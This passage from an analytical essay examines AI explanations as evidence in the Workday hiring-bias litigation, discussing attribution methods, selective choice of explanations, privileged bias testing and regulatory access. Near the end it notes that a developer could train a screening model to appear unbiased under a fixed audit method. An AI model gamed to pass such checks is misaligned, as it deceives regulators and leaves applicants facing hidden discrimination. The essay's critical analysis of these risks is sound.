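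The plaintiffs may not be able to do better with the data they have. Workday says that the records contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, and that the expert gave no opinion on causation. In May 2026 a magistrate judge declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. She did order Workday to produce the workforce diversity records it keeps for the federal government, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring. These records could show what Workday knew about disparities, though they cover one employer out of thousands.

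Before explaining a score, someone must establish that the application was scored. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 people "there is no evidence" that its AI features processed their applications. Each customer chooses whether to switch the features on. A log of which features ran on each application would settle the question, which an attribution cannot do.

If there was a score, a word-level explanation could help show how the harm arose. In the disability claim, it might show that an eight-month gap in the applicant's work history lowered the score. An expert could then fill the gap with ordinary employment, resubmit the resume and see whether the score rose. To connect this to disability, the plaintiffs would also need statistics showing that such gaps are more common among disabled applicants. A claim based on proxies is much stronger with evidence of both the mechanism and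 the disparity.

A written reason from the system is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, because language models can leave out a factor that decided the outcome. It also addresses motive, which plaintiffs do not have to prove in a disparate impact claim. It would be mainly useful later in the case. Under federal law on race and sex discrimination, once plaintiffs prove a disparate impact, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. That defence would be damaged if the system's stated reason was a missing skill that the resume plainly lists.

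### When the explainer has something to lose

Developers debugging a model want explanations to reveal its faults, but a company defending a decision has the opposite interest, and it usually chooses the method, the baseline and the wording. Shanklin and colleagues cite work arguing that the ambiguity of post-hoc explanations lets providers choose ones that are hard to contest. Suppose five defensible methods would each highlight a discriminatory word 80% of the time, independently of one another. At least one would miss it in 67% of cases (1 − 0.8⁵), and the company could present that one. Real methods share some errors, so the true figure would probably be lower. An applicant who receives one explanation cannot tell how many others the company tried.

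Requiring faithfulness does not remove this problem, because a true explanation can still be convenient for whoever gives it. The screener gave the chess captain a 0.41 chance of an interview, below the employer's cut-off of 0.5. Deleting "women's" would have raised her chance to 0.62. Suppose that three more years of experience would have raised it to 0.55. The employer could then truthfully tell her that she would have got an interview with three more years of experience. She could test this and find it correct without learning that the screener penalised a word associated with her sex.

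In the Workday case, one side could control which tests the other side saw. The magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had said in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias, but she held that mentioning the tests outside the litigation did not waive the privilege. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction to keep this protection. The advice is lawful and sensible for the client, but it means that plaintiffs may never see the most relevant tests.

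A regulator could remove much of the company's choice by fixing the method, the baseline and the number of reasons before any dispute arises. It could also require the company to test whether changing words that indicate a protected attribute changes the decision, and to report the result whatever other reasons it gives. That test would have exposed the penalty on "women's". But a developer who knows the method in advance can train a model to appear unbiased under it.

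Independent access is harder for a company to defeat, because an expert who can query the model chooses her own edits after seeing the resume and does not have to accept the company's list. European law provides part of this access. Under the CJEU's ruling, a company must submit disputed trade secrets to a court or authority instead of withholding them. Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office can appoint outside experts and order a company to provide access to its system, explain it, and retain data. But these powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying model and systems built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation through those authorities, but this is less useful than being able to run the model.

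This reply works for a regulator or a court-appointed expert with access to the right model, but it does little for an applicant who has only a letter. The right model can also be hard to find. The classes proposed in the Workday case span six years and hundreds of employers. Workday says two companies built the three challenged features, trained them on different data and let each customer configure them. An expert would need the version and settings in use on the day of each rejection. If nobody kept them, she could test the current software thoroughly and still not know why an earlier version ranked an applicant where it did.
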